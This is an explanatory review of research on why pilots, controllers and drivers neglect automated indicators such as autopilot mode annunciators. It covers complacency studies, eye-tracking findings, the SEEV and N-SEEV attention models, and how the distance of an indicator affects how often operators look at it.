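# Redesigning displays so that operators look at automated indicators: position, integration and salience

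## Why operators stop looking at automated indicators

Many jobs that people once did by hand now consist largely of watching a machine do them. An autopilot flies the climb and the cruise, a program compares aircraft paths for a controller, and the person in charge is supposed to check that the machine is doing the right thing. To do this, they rely on automated indicators, which are display elements that show the state or output of an automated system, such as a lamp, a symbol or a few letters of text. Operators are meant to check these indicators, but they often stop, and then they miss the system's failures. One family of remedies changes only the display. Designers move the indicator, merge it with other data or make its changes more conspicuous. How much these remedies can achieve depends on why operators stop looking.

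*Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, by Mumaw and Billman, reports on twenty airline pilots who flew a simulated Boeing 747-400 from San Francisco to Los Angeles. During the cruise they received a new altitude, and when they entered it into the flight computer, the autopilot switched to a vertical mode called VNAV ALT. In this mode, the aircraft will not begin its descent at the planned point unless the pilot takes an extra step. The switch changed a few letters on the mode annunciator, the cockpit display that names the active autopilot and autothrottle modes. Only four of the twenty pilots restored the right mode in time, and many of the others were surprised when the aircraft stayed level.

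Similar things happen on passenger flights. On 4 March 2024 a Boeing 737 carrying 163 passengers began its takeoff from Bristol, and the autothrottle, which moves the thrust levers to the calculated setting, disconnected just as it should have taken over. One pilot switched it back on almost at once, but it went into an armed mode in which it does not move the levers. They stayed where a pilot had left them, at 84.5% fan speed instead of 92.8%. According to the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) in 2024, both pilots missed the wrong setting, although the airline's procedures called for a thrust check at 80 knots. The aircraft crossed the end of the runway at a height of about 10 feet. The AAIB also found that four days later, at London Stansted, a captain took over the controls without realising that the autopilot and autothrust were not engaged, and the aircraft sank about 550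 feet before either pilot noticed. Flight recorders do not record where pilots look, so nobody can tell from the data whether these crews never glanced at the automation's status or glanced at it and drew the wrong conclusion.

Researchers need to track eye movements to separate those two possibilities. Operators sample an information source when they look at it from time to time to update what they know of it. Each look has a sampling cost: the time it takes, the movement of eyes or head, and the attention taken from other tasks. An eye tracker records the direction of gaze, and researchers divide the display or scene into areas of interest, for which they count looks separately. An area's dwell share is the percentage of viewing time spent on it. The areas can be very small. In the 747 experiment, the team drew separate ones for the pitch, roll and autothrottle parts of the annunciator,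 as Mumaw (2000) showed in *What's it doing now?*, a talk he gave when the analysis was just beginning.

### The complacency effect

*Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the classic demonstration. Participants did three tasks at once in a simplified flight simulation. They kept a moving target centred and managed fuel between tanks manually. The third task, monitoring a set of engine gauges for malfunctions, was automated, and participants had to catch any malfunction the automation failed to correct. The automation's reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between a high and a low level for others. Participants in the constant condition detected 33% of the automation's failures, compared with 82% in the variable condition. When the gauges were the only task, participants detected nearly all the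 failures.

Psychologists call this pattern the complacency effect, in which operators are worse at detecting a system's malfunctions when automation handles the task than when they do it manually. The name is a little unfair because it suggests a character flaw. People monitored almost perfectly when they had nothing else to do. When they had two other tasks and nothing new prompted them to check the automated system, they stopped catching its failures, even though the gauges were legible enough throughout.

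Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experimental literature and concluded that complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not overcome it. This is a fair part of the case for redesigning displays, because if practice does not help and the other tasks have to stay, making each look take less effort is one of the few things left to try. But the increase from 33% to 82% came from a change in how the automation behaved, while the display stayed the same. A new layout would have to be very effective to match that. Still, no one would make a working system less dependable just to keep its operator attentive.

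Detection rates do not show where people were looking. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, recorded the eye movements of air traffic controllers who worked with an aid that predicts conflicts (pairs of aircraft on course to come too close together). When the aid failed to flag a conflict, the controllers who missed it had looked less at the radar than those who caught it. This is only a correlation between people, and controllers who look less at the radar may differ in other ways too. The radar shows the raw evidence that the controllers could have used to check the aid. Pilots tend to neglect the automated indicators instead.

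In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*, Foroughi and colleagues (2019) had 96 people monitor three automated displays side by side, which were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable. The participants divided their looks about evenly among the three, regardless of reliability. Their detection of failures also barely changed with reliability, though a heavier workload made it worse. They overlooked misses, in which the automation failed to report something it should have, about two and a half times as often as false alarms. This is probably because a false alarm puts something on the screen to question, while a miss leaves the screen unchanged and operators have to go looking for it with little to prompt them.

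### How rarely people check

The fullest account of pilots' habits comes from the 747 flight described above, which Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens published in 2007 as *Pilots' Monitoring Strategies and Performance on Automated Flight Decks*. Twenty pilots, ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines, flew for about an hour with an experimenter in the other seat. They spent 31% of the time looking at the primary flight display, which shows airspeed, altitude and attitude, and 25% looking at the navigation display. They spent 2.5% looking at the mode annunciator, according to Sarter (2024), in *Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft*, a review for the US Federal Aviation Administration. Glances at the annunciator lasted 0.40 seconds on average, compared with 0.60 seconds for the other instruments on the same screen. At 2.5% of the time and 0.40 seconds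 per glance, pilots looked at it roughly once every sixteen seconds on average, though the glances were surely not evenly spaced.

The annunciator is at the top of the primary flight display, the screen the pilots looked at most, so distance does not explain much of why they rarely looked at it. They read the numbers right beside it, which show what the aircraft is doing, and neglected the letters that show what the automation is set to do. Altitude and airspeed matter whether the pilot or the automation is flying, and if they are right, the mode is probably right too, so checking it infrequently may be reasonable. The habit fails when a wrong mode has no visible effect yet. With VNAV ALT in level cruise, for example, every flight instrument reads correctly until the aircraft fails to begin its descent.

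Other simulator studies in Sarter's review give different figures. Huettig and colleagues (1999) found that the annunciator had a dwell share of 4.7% in an Airbus A340 simulator, but they tested only a handful of crews. Dill and Young (2015) reported that at least one of the two pilots was looking at it for about 12% of the flight. The pilot flying returned to it every 9.5 seconds and the pilot monitoring every 4.1 seconds. The 12% figure is higher partly because it counts looks by both pilots. Their ten crews also flew one approach after another, some with equipment failures or unexpected clearances, and Sarter observes that pilots look at the annunciator more during automated approaches. So 2.5% should not be treated as a fixed property of pilots. Even at the highest of these figures, pilots look at the annunciator far less than at the basic flight instruments.

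A dwell share is an average, so it can hide the one long gap that mattered. Mumaw and Billman therefore list two further measures: the time between successive looks at an area, which they call neglect latency, and whether the operator looked after a particular event. Björklund and colleagues (2006) used the second in a Boeing 737 simulator, where twelve professional pilots went through 418 mode changes. The pilots looked at the annunciator within 10 seconds of 47% of the changes and between 10 and 20 seconds after another 13%. They never looked at the remaining 40%. Whether the pilot or the automation had triggered the change made no significant difference. The result for pilot-triggered changes is more telling, because a pilot who has just pressed a button knows that a change is due and roughly what it should be, yet the pilots often did not check that the system had accepted it. Years before,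 Mumaw had raised a related concern that pilots select modes on one panel and have to read the result on another.

Drivers show a similar decline over several days. In *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 45 people supervise a simulated car that steered, accelerated and braked by itself on five 25-minute commutes. The instrument cluster showed the speed, the speed limit and whether the automation was on. The share of time people spent looking at the cluster fell over the five drives and was significantly lower on the fourth and fifth than on the first. The share of time they spent looking away from the road stayed at around 20%, probably because a camera system warned them after five seconds of looking away. They presumably spent more of that time looking at the quiz and video apps on the tablet beside them.

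Of the 45 drivers, 23 used a version that regularly met situations it could not handle and announced that it was handing back control. They looked at the cluster more than the other 22, whose system handled every situation until the last drive. This fits the 1993 result, in that people kept checking a system when they regularly met its limits. The evidence is only suggestive, because the two groups took part in separate studies several months apart, most participants were men in their twenties, and drivers who looked at the cluster may have been checking the speedometer.

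The last drive ended with a different kind of failure, in which the car did not respond to a 10 km/h sign or the construction barrier behind it, while the symbol for active automation stayed green. Of the 22 drivers whose system had never shown a limit, 19 stepped in only after passing the sign and two hit the barrier. Looking at the indicator more often would not have helped them, because it showed only that the automation was on, and they needed to watch the road to see that the car was not responding.

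### Looking without taking in

Even when an indicator carries the necessary information, pilots can look at it and miss the problem. At three points in the 747 flight, the experimenters made the annunciator show a mode that did not belong in that phase of flight. Each time, ten to twelve of the twenty pilots looked at it, but Sarter reports that only one pilot, early in the descent, noticed something was wrong. That is one detection in about thirty to thirty-six opportunities among pilots who looked. The test was harsh because the false annunciations did not change the aircraft's behaviour, so a pilot who cross-checked altitude and speed would have found everything in order. However, VNAV ALT was a real mode that did affect the flight, and nine of the sixteen pilots who failed to correct it had looked at its annunciation.

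Operators can look at an indicator and still not use its information, for several reasons. Casner and Schooler (2015) found that pilots' thoughts sometimes wander from whatever they are looking at. Operators may also attend to the display but see what they expect to see, a form of inattentional blindness. In an experiment by Simons and Chabris (1999), close to half of the viewers who were following one element of a video did not notice a person in a gorilla suit walk through the scene. Mumaw and Billman give the crash of Spanair flight 5022 as an aviation example, in which a visual check of the flaps before takeoff did not reveal that the setting was wrong. Sometimes operators read the indicator correctly but do not know what it implies. The surprise of the pilots whose aircraft failed to descend suggests that this happened to at least some of them.

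Sarter suggests that pilots' glances at the annunciator may be short because mode names are easy to read, so 0.40 seconds is enough. But Diez and colleagues (2001) interrupted five Boeing 777 pilots in mid-flight to ask what their instruments had shown, and found that they remembered altitude and airspeed well but modes badly. The pilots often knew that a mode was engaged but not which one. They had also tended to look 200 to 300 milliseconds longer at the indications they later recalled correctly. The sample is very small, but together with the false modes that nearly everyone failed to notice, it suggests that the glances may be too brief or too routine for pilots to take much in.

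Eye tracking can also underestimate what operators notice, because people pick up some things, especially movement, without looking straight at them. A pilot may notice a fast-moving altitude tape in peripheral vision. Reading a changed mode name that way is much harder, so operators who don't look at a text indicator have usually missed its information.

Display redesign most directly addresses the first kind of failure, in which the operator never looks at the indicator. Moving an indicator closer reduces the effort of checking it, and making its changes more noticeable can draw the operator's eyes at the right moment. Neither improves a pilot's understanding of what VNAV ALT will do at the top of the descent, and in experiments, moving an indicator closer has not always restored the detection of failures. In the VNAV ALT case, nine of the sixteen pilots who missed the problem had looked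 at the annunciator in its existing position, so a better position could have helped at most the other seven, who apparently had not looked.

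## Predicting where operators look with the SEEV model

Before moving an indicator, a designer needs to estimate how often operators should look at it and how often they will. Neither is obvious. The 747 pilots who apparently never looked at the VNAV ALT annunciation should have looked at it on that flight. But a habit that fails once can still be the best one over many flights, because every look takes time and effort.

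### How often an operator should look

John Senders, an American engineer and psychologist, studied the first of these questions in the 1950s and 1960s. He had people watch four or six dials whose pointers moved unpredictably and press a switch whenever a pointer passed a set angle. Each pointer had its own bandwidth, the highest frequency in its signal, so a high-bandwidth pointer moved fast and passed the set angle often. Senders applied the Nyquist–Shannon theorem from signal theory, under which reconstructing a signal requires sampling it at a rate of at least twice its bandwidth. By this rule, people should look at each dial at a rate proportional to its bandwidth. Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter recount in *Visual sampling processes revisited* that how often his five participants looked at a dial did rise almost linearly with its bandwidth.

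People follow the rule only loosely, though. Senders's six dials had bandwidths from 0.03 to 0.48 hertz, and the theorem requires 2.4 looks per second to cover them all, which is hard to sustain. In *Expectancy or Salience?*, Eisma, Bakay and de Winter (2023) gave the same task to 33 students. Even with the layout that was easiest to scan, the students looked at the fastest dial a little over half as often as the theorem requires and at the slowest nearly three times as often, according to the line the researchers fitted to their looks.

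When automation works well, its gauge stays still, and a mode name can stay the same for an hour of cruise. The bandwidth of such an automated indicator is then close to zero, so the rule awkwardly implies that the operator should hardly ever look at it.

Senders's rule leaves out the penalties for looking and for missing a failure. In *On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample*, Sheridan (1970) treated how often to look as a decision about payoffs. A supervisor looks at a process, resets the controls using the best information available, and waits before looking again. Sheridan's procedure finds the wait that gives the highest payoff.

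A much simpler version (not Sheridan's own) shows the trade-off. Suppose that each look carries a penalty c, that failures arrive at an average rate of λ per second, and that an undetected failure adds a penalty h per second. If the operator looks every T seconds, a failure goes unnoticed for T/2 seconds on average. The total penalty per second is c/T for the looks plus λhT/2 for the failures, which is lowest when T = √(2c/λh). Suppose also that the penalty for a look equals the penalty for one second of undetected failure. If the machine fails every half hour on average, the best interval is 60 seconds. If it fails every 50 hours, a hundred times less often, the best interval is ten minutes, so the operator should look a tenth as often.

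The psychologist Neville Moray concluded that when automation hardly ever fails, looking at it rarely can be the optimal strategy, even though an operator who follows that strategy will still miss failures. If an experimenter scores a failure as missed unless the operator reports it within a minute, an operator who correctly looks every ten minutes will miss nine failures in ten. To establish complacency, in Moray's view, a researcher has to work out the optimal rate of looking and show that the operator fell below it; poor detection is not enough. In a passage that Aerossurance's *Complacency* quotes, Moray and Inagaki (2000) objected that the word "complacency" blames the operator for failing to detect signals. Their objection applies to the 1993 gauge experiment of Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, because the 33% detection rate does not by itself show that the participants looked too seldom.

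The optimal monitoring strategy is hard to work out. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* describes an attempt to do so for a flight simulation in which one of several tasks was automated. In this model the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was, which conflicts with the square-root formula above and with the usual reading of Moray. Participants with constant, highly reliable automation monitored at a higher cost than the others, so they did fall short of the optimum. But they became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made them less efficient. The optimum depends so heavily on which costs the model includes that calling a strategy "optimal" means little unless those costs are stated.

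People can also err by looking too often. In *Supervisory sampling and control*, participants predicted a wandering signal and incurred an explicit penalty for each sample. They tended to avoid long intervals between samples, even when the optimal strategy called for them. Pilots face no explicit penalty for each look, and other tasks draw their eyes away, so they may not show this tendency in a cockpit.

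A low dwell share therefore doesn't prove that an operator is monitoring badly, and a designer should start from how long the operator has to catch a failure. A pilot has only a few seconds to catch an autothrottle that drops out on the takeoff roll, but has until the planned start of the descent to catch that the aircraft has wrongly entered VNAV ALT in cruise. In the cruise case, one look is enough if the pilot understands what it shows.

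### The formula and its four scores

To predict how often operators will in fact look, the psychologist Christopher Wickens and his colleagues have been developing the SEEV model since 2001. Its name lists its four terms: salience, effort, expectancy and value. Gore, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *A Computational Implementation of a Human Attention Guiding Mechanism in MIDAS v5*, write it as

P = sS − efEF + exEX + vV

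P stands for the probability that the operator looks at a given area of interest. The capital letters are scores for that area, and the small letters are weights for how strongly each score affects where this operator looks. Effort has a minus sign because it makes looking less likely. The modeller converts the sum for each area into a share of looks by dividing it by the total for all areas.

MIDAS is NASA software that simulates a person at work in a cockpit or control room, and Gore and colleagues built SEEV into its fifth version. Their scoring rules assign salience to events rather than displays, so a screen is salient only while something on it is alerting. The analyst gives 1 for a change with no increase in brightness, 2 for one that also increases brightness, 3 for one that also changes position, and 4 for repeated flashing. A mode name that changes to another name in the same colour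 and brightness would score 1.

The software calculates effort by dividing the angle between the area the simulated operator is looking at and the next area by 90 degrees, up to a maximum of 1. This score reflects only the movement needed to look at an indicator. It leaves out the time needed to read the indicator and the attention taken from other tasks, so a lamp and a line of abbreviations at the same angle get the same score.

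Expectancy is the operator's sense of how often something happens in an area, and modellers substitute the event rate for it, as Senders did. The analyst chooses none, low, moderate or high, which the software converts to 0, .333, .666 and 1. Only unpredictable change counts, so an altimeter that unwinds at a steady rate in a controlled descent has a bandwidth of zero, although its numbers keep changing.

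To calculate an area's value, the analyst rates how important each current task is and how relevant the area is to each task, multiplies the two ratings for each task, and adds up the products. In an example from Gore and colleagues, avoiding a collision has an importance of .8 and holding speed and heading has .2. The front window has a relevance of .6 to the first task and .1 to the second, so its value is .8 × .6 + .2 × .1 = .5. The primary flight display has a relevance of 0 to avoiding a collision and .4 to holding speed and heading, so its value is .08. An area's value changes with the task, and so does how often people look at it. Drivers check the speedometer more often when keeping to a speed matters more than following the car ahead, according to *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2021).

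An analyst can measure effort with a protractor and rate salience from a drawing of the display. Expectancy and value come from judgement, usually an experienced operator's, and two analysts may well disagree about them.

### A worked example

The formula describes where people actually look, including when they glance at an unimportant flashing light or fail to check an instrument because it is far away. Wickens also uses a prescriptive form for where they should look. It drops salience and effort and multiplies expectancy by value, as in an expected-value calculation.

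The table applies both forms to an operator with two manual tasks and an automated gauge. The scores are invented and run from 0 to 1, and every weight is 1.

| Area | S | EF | EX | V | S − EF + EX + V | Predicted share | EX × V | Prescribed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main task | .5 | .1 | .9 | .9 | 2.2 | 55% | .81 | 66% |
| Second manual task | .5 | .3 | .6 | .6 | 1.4 | 35% | .36 | 29% |
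| Automated gauge | .3 | .6 | .1 | .6 | 0.4 | 10% | .06 | 5% |

The gauge is as valuable as the second manual task, but it gets fewer than a third as many looks because little happens on it and it is less conspicuous and out of the way.

If the designer moves the gauge next to the main task, from 54 degrees away to 9, its effort falls from .6 to .1 on the MIDAS scale. Its score rises from 0.4 to 0.9, the total for all three areas rises from 4.0 to 4.5, and the gauge's share doubles to 20%. Leaving the gauge where it is and raising its salience from .3 to .8 has the same effect, because the model adds its terms and either change raises the score by .5.

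The prescribed share stays at about 5% because neither change makes the gauge's information more important or its failures more frequent. A designer can use the descriptive form to predict where operators will look with a new layout, and the prescriptive form to set a target that the layout does not affect. In this example, the target gives no reason to want more looks at the gauge. The extra looks also reduce the main task's share from 55% to 49% and the second task's from 35% to 31%. If those tasks include watching for traffic, the redesign may have made operators worse at that while improving their monitoring of a reliable machine.

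The gap between 10% and 5% should be interpreted cautiously, however, because the prescriptive form multiplies where the descriptive form adds, and multiplying pushes low scores down. Adding expectancy and value would give the gauge 19%. The prescribed share is also very sensitive to expectancy, which nobody knows well. If the gauge's expectancy is .2 instead of .1, its share goes from 5% to 9%. For automation that has never failed in service, an analyst might reasonably enter "none" for expectancy. The product is then zero, which means that the operator should never look, however terrible a failure would be. A designer who relies on the prescriptive form should at least try several values for expectancy.

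It also leaves out the effort of looking. By the square-root formula, operators should look more often when looking takes less effort, so moving an indicator closer should raise the optimal rate as well as the actual one. A fixed target of 5% therefore somewhat understates the case for moving the indicator.

Designers can also use the model in reverse, adjusting the display until people's looking habits match the target. Eisma (2021), in *Visual Attention in Human−Machine Interaction*, calls this the normative use of the model. Wickens and McCarley (2008) reduced it to two rules: make salience follow value, and put sources that change often close together. An automated indicator is valuable, so by the first rule it should be salient, but it seldom changes, so by the second rule the central space should go to something else. That may be sound advice for an indicator that matters only when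 it changes, because it can sit further out if the change itself attracts the operator's eyes.

### From looking to noticing

A share of looks does not tell a designer whether operators will notice a particular failure. N-SEEV, with N for noticing, extends the model to single events. Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen*, used it to predict what pilots might miss under NextGen, the planned overhaul of American air traffic control. It works as follows:

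1. SEEV moves a simulated eye around the display, from one area to the next, at two fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second.
2. At some moment the event appears, for instance a lamp coming on. It has its own salience, expectancy and value.
3. The model takes the eccentricity, the angle between the point where the eye is resting and the event. The larger the angle, the longer the eye tends to take to reach the event.
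4. The eye goes on moving, and the model records the time until it lands on the event.
5. The modeller repeats this, a thousand times in the 2009 study. The eye is in a different place each time the event appears, so the result is a spread of noticing times.
6. A run counts as a miss if the eye has not reached the event within a time limit of 7.5 seconds. The proportion of such runs is the predicted miss rate.

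An operator who makes two fixations per second makes 15 in 7.5 seconds. Assume that each fixation's chance of landing on the gauge equals the gauge's share of looks in the worked example, and that the event does nothing to attract the eye. At a share of 10%, the operator would then miss the event with a probability of .9 to the power of 15, or 21%. At a share of 20%, the probability would be 3.5%. This calculation is cruder than N-SEEV, but it shows why a modest rise in the share of looks can matter a lot when the operator has only seconds to notice something, and much less when the operator has ten minutes.

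The same kind of arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how well mode changes attract pilots' eyes. The 747 pilots glanced at the annunciator about once every 16 seconds. If those glances had come at random times, one would have followed a mode change within 10 seconds about 46% of the time. Björklund and colleagues observed almost the same rate, 47%, in their 737 simulator. The match may be luck, since the aircraft and crews differed and real glances are not random, but it is what one would expect if the change on the display did almost nothing to draw a glance.

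Anyone can calculate SEEV shares by hand or in a spreadsheet, but N-SEEV needs software. The version described in *N-SEEV* (Steelman-Allen, McCarley and colleagues, 2009) produces the share of attention for each area, the likelihood that gaze will move between any two areas, and the number of eye movements needed to reach a new event. The second output is useful for layout because it shows which pairs of instruments operators will repeatedly look back and forth between.

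Before SEEV, MIDAS users had to enter the scan pattern themselves. In one cockpit model, an experienced airline pilot helped fill in a table of probabilities for each phase of flight, such as .90 for the captain's left-front window during landing. That works for cockpits already in use, but designers of a new display have no scan pattern to enter. SEEV predicts one from the layout and the tasks. *SEEV Modeler* (2021) presents a prototype with a graphical interface for practitioners who do not program. The prototype fitted eye movements in driving scenarios about as well as earlier mathematical versions had, but it had practical problems that its developers still needed to fix.

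### How well the predictions fit

SEEV predicts scanning well. Wickens, Sebok and colleagues (2009), in *NT-SEEV*, compared its predictions with pilots' eye movements in the 747 experiment and found a correlation of .85. In three studies of light aircraft, SEEV accounted for over 90% of the differences in dwell share between areas. But these correlations depend mostly on the areas that get the most looking. If a model is right about the 747 pilots' two main displays but gives the annunciator a 5% share instead of 2.5%, the correlation barely drops, even though the prediction for the one indicator that a designer of automation cares about is twice the actual figure.

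*NT-SEEV* reports the highest correlations for noticing, above .95, but they are the least informative because the model was fitted to the same data. The data come from an experiment by Nikolic, Orr and Sarter (2004), in which people had to notice simulated mode changes amid different amounts of clutter. The modellers ran the model repeatedly and kept the settings that best matched the results, including the 7.5-second limit. The correlations therefore show that N-SEEV can reproduce them, but testing its predictions would require data that were not used to choose the settings.

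Wickens, Hooey and colleagues tried to provide this. They searched for realistic flight-simulator studies in which something unexpected happened, such as an aircraft straying onto the runway or a warning light coming on. They found 34 studies and could sort 25 of them by phase of flight, whether the event was outside or in the cockpit, how surprising it was, and whether the pilots had a HUD or a flight-path tunnel (a drawn corridor to fly through). They added up the events and the misses across studies, so larger studies counted for more. They had also hoped to use accident reports, but in nearly all the relevant ones the pilots had eventually noticed the problem, and nobody could tell when without eye tracking or video.

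Pilots missed 32% of the events on average. Outside the cockpit, they missed 50% of surprising events, meaning the first or only one in an experiment, and 23% of later ones. Inside the cockpit, they missed 41% of both kinds. Wickens and colleagues had not expected this, and they suspect that the two sets of cockpit studies differed in other ways. If the result is real, it is a problem for automated indicators, because experiencing one event did not make pilots any better at noticing the next one on their instruments.

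The modellers then simulated six conditions, arranged as three comparisons: events outside or inside the cockpit, surprising or less surprising events, and flying with or without the tunnel. Predicted and observed miss rates correlated at .73. All six predictions were within 14 percentage points of the observed rate, and four were within 7.

A correlation of .73 is respectable for a model of something as erratic as noticing, but it rests on only six points. With six independent points, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −.2 to .97. These points are not independent, because the less surprising events outside the window are used in two of the three comparisons.

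Wickens and colleagues had also changed the model since the earlier experiment. They acknowledge that they had "no firm basis" for the 7.5-second limit beyond its fit to the data, and that it also gave the best correlation with the pooled studies. They set the expectancy and value of the attitude display to 1, the maximum, to represent the tunnel, and to .4 and .3 without it. They also raised the value of the outside view by 60% for pilots without the tunnel. They explain these choices, which are reasonable, but they made them knowing which way the real pilots' results had gone. A stricter test would be to set the scores for a new display and record the predicted miss rates before testing any pilots.

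N-SEEV's largest error is that it underestimates the effect of surprise. The observed gap between surprising and less surprising events was 2.7 times the predicted gap. Part of this discrepancy may come from the mix of studies, because more of the surprising events occurred with the tunnel display. The modellers also suggest that the first failure a person encounters may differ in kind from an infrequent one, whereas N-SEEV only lowers expectancy from .2 to 0. When reliable automation fails, it is nearly always the first failure the operator has seen, so the model is weakest on the events designers most need it to predict.

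Independent data exist for less surprising signals. In *Theory-based Models of Attention in Visual Workspaces*, Steelman, McCarley and their colleagues (2017) tested the models with people who monitored displays as their only task or alongside others, and concluded that the models predict performance well enough to guide layouts. Steelman, McCarley and Wickens (2011) point out in *Modeling the Control of Attention in Visual Workspaces* that salience alone does not guarantee that an operator will notice an alert, because the operator's tasks and the surrounding display also matter. This is easy to overlook when warning-light standards deal mainly with brightness and flashing.

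### Salience or expectancy?

In Senders's task, which produced the data from which the model grew, the fast dials are where a person should expect events, but they also visibly move the most. People might look at them because they have learned the event rates, or because movement in the corner of the eye draws them. Senders tried to rule out the second explanation by spacing the dials widely and using thin pointers, but a 2018 repeat by Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter, with 86 participants, gave reason to doubt that this worked. According to *Visual sampling processes revisited*, people did not visit each dial at a steady rate. They tended to look at a dial when its pointer was moving fast, which they probably could not have known without peripheral vision.

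*Expectancy or Salience?* reports the direct test, in which 33 students watched seven one-minute videos of six dials, once normally and once through a gaze-contingent window. The window is a circle slightly larger than one dial that follows the eyes, and the rest of the screen is blank. The event rates were the same in both conditions, so the students should have spread their looks in much the same way if learned expectancy guided their eyes.

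With a full view, the students made 0.47 more looks per second for each additional hertz of bandwidth, compared with only 0.095 with the window. They caught 47% of the threshold crossings with a full view and 31% with the window. Fast movement attracted looks with a full view but had almost no effect with the window. Much of the effect that researchers since Senders had credited to expectancy therefore seems to have been due to salience.

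The experiment probably exaggerates this. Each video had a new arrangement of dials, so the students had only one minute to learn which were fast, whereas some of Senders's participants practised for up to 30 hours. Even so, the students shifted their looks towards the faster dials, including when they viewed them through the window. The window also made them more passive in general, with longer looks and fewer key presses. Eisma and colleagues think people might rely more on expectancy after hours of practice with a single layout, which airline pilots have.

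An automated gauge that is working normally and sits still is low in both salience and expectancy, and SEEV fits cannot show which of the two keeps operators from looking. If the cause is mainly low salience, designers can help by making changes on the gauge move or flash. If it is mainly low expectancy, a brighter change may still draw operators' eyes when it happens, but it will do little to encourage routine checks between changes. Only those checks protect against a failure that produces no change on the display.

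The evidence on effort is more reassuring, because the researchers moved the same dials around. When the fast dials were in the middle of the panel, looks rose by 0.83 per second for each hertz of bandwidth. When they were at the edges, the layout that required the most eye travel, looks rose by only 0.21. So distance affects how well people distribute their looks, even on a single 24-inch monitor where neighbouring dials are about 11 degrees apart.

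SEEV and N-SEEV are therefore better for comparing layouts than for forecasting how many failures operators will miss. Wickens and colleagues say that such models may not find the best design, but can often identify a poor one and narrow down what is worth testing with pilots. For future cockpits, they predicted that a pilot who has to monitor a traffic display would miss 52% of surprising events outside the window, and 83% while also dealing with an engine failure. The increase is plausible, but both figures are for a pilot flying alone and depend on all the assumptions about the time limit and the scores.

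N-SEEV also equates noticing with looking. It therefore underestimates how well people notice events they can detect from the corner of the eye, such as a flash, and overestimates how well they notice text. In the 747 experiment, it would have counted pilots' looks at the false modes as successes, although only one pilot noticed anything wrong.

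## Moving an indicator closer to the operator's main task

Effort is the easiest of the four terms in the SEEV model for a designer to change, because it depends mostly on where the indicator is. In the worked example, moving a gauge from 54 degrees away to 9 degrees doubled its predicted share of looks. That prediction assumes that effort is proportional to the angle, which the experiments only partly support. Designers also hope that operators who look at the gauge more often will catch more of its failures, but the experiments give less support for this.

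### What a look costs

*Information Access Effort* (Warden, Wickens and colleagues, 2022) defines the term in its title as the mental or physical effort of moving attention from one place to another, and divides that effort into zones by angle. A person can take in two pieces of information within about 3 degrees of each other without moving the eyes. Up to about 20 or 25 degrees, an eye movement is enough. Beyond that, the person has to turn the head, and eventually the shoulders and body, and the effort increases faster with distance. On a screen 70 centimetres away, 3 degrees is a little under 4 centimetres and 25 degrees is about 33.

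The boundaries are approximate. In *Eye and Head Movements in the Acquisition of Visual Information*, Stern, Brown and colleagues concluded that people sometimes turn their heads to identify something only 10 degrees away, although they inferred this from the size of eye movements rather than measuring head movements. Harder tasks make such head movements more likely.

If effort does rise in this uneven way, a designer gains most by moving an indicator across a boundary. Moving a gauge from 54 degrees to 9 spares the operator a head turn at every look. If the gauge moves only from 20 degrees to 10, the operator still makes one eye movement per look, although the MIDAS scoring rule would lower the gauge's effort score by .11.

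Warden and colleagues tested the uneven rise with 26 students who wore a HoloLens 2, a headset that overlays virtual images on the real surroundings. In one task, the students judged whether a two-digit number was above or below 45. In the other, they subtracted one number from another and compared the difference with 37. The number they needed appeared 2, 16, 32 or 50 degrees to the right of where they were looking. At 50 degrees, they had to turn their heads to bring it into the headset's field of view.

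Distance had no significant effect on the students' speed or accuracy in either task, although greater distance should have made them slower and less accurate, especially beyond 16 degrees. When the researchers pooled the tasks, errors increased between 2 and 16 degrees. They suggest that at 16 degrees the students moved only their eyes and sometimes failed to bring the number into sharp focus, whereas at 32 degrees they turned their heads and saw it clearly. This is plausible, but the increase was barely significant, and the researchers tested for it after noticing the trend.

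The students also did all the trials at each distance in one block, so they knew roughly where the next number would appear. The experiment tested only horizontal distance, while some earlier studies had found vertical distance to be a greater hindrance, which matters for instruments below a windscreen. *Information Access Effort* (2023), a later paper with the same main title, reports three experiments that tested both directions, on a flat screen as well as in a headset. Greater separation again did not worsen performance.

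Greater separation did slow people down in a different task. In *Information Access Costs with a Wide-Angle Desktop Display*, Poole, Warden and colleagues (2023) showed people grid coordinates in one place and a map in another, and asked whether the coordinates fell inside a marked zone. As the separation grew from 16 to 128 degrees, response times rose linearly, while errors stayed about the same. Poole, Warden and colleagues (2025) repeated the task in a headset in *Information Access Costs With an Augmented Reality Head-Mounted Display*. Response times rose considerably more steeply, and head movements began to add more time at around 32 degrees. The map task probably requires several looks back and forth, so the distance slows people more than once. Checking a lamp takes one look, so the number tasks are probably the closer comparison.

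In all these experiments, however, participants had to look at the number to answer without guessing. The results therefore show how demanding a look is for a person who has already decided to make it, whereas an operator supervising an autopilot is free to skip it. Warden and colleagues suggest that drivers who fail to check the blind spot are put off by the physical effort of turning the head and body, since the turn takes so little time. Effort too small to have a measurable effect on response times could still make people look less often.

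### Relying on memory when looking takes effort

Copying experiments measure how often people look when they are free to choose. In a task that Dana Ballard and his colleagues introduced in the 1990s, a person reproduces a pattern of coloured blocks and may look back at the original at any time. Luo and Franchak (2025), in *Learning to Efficiently Gather Visual Information Using the Eyes, Head, and Body*, recount that people looked back repeatedly and copied one block at a time, even though they could memorise four in a single look. Pelz, in *Visual Representations*, explains that if people are balancing memory against eye movements, moving the original and the copy further apart should make them memorise more and look less. Ballard's group found this effect once a look required a head movement.

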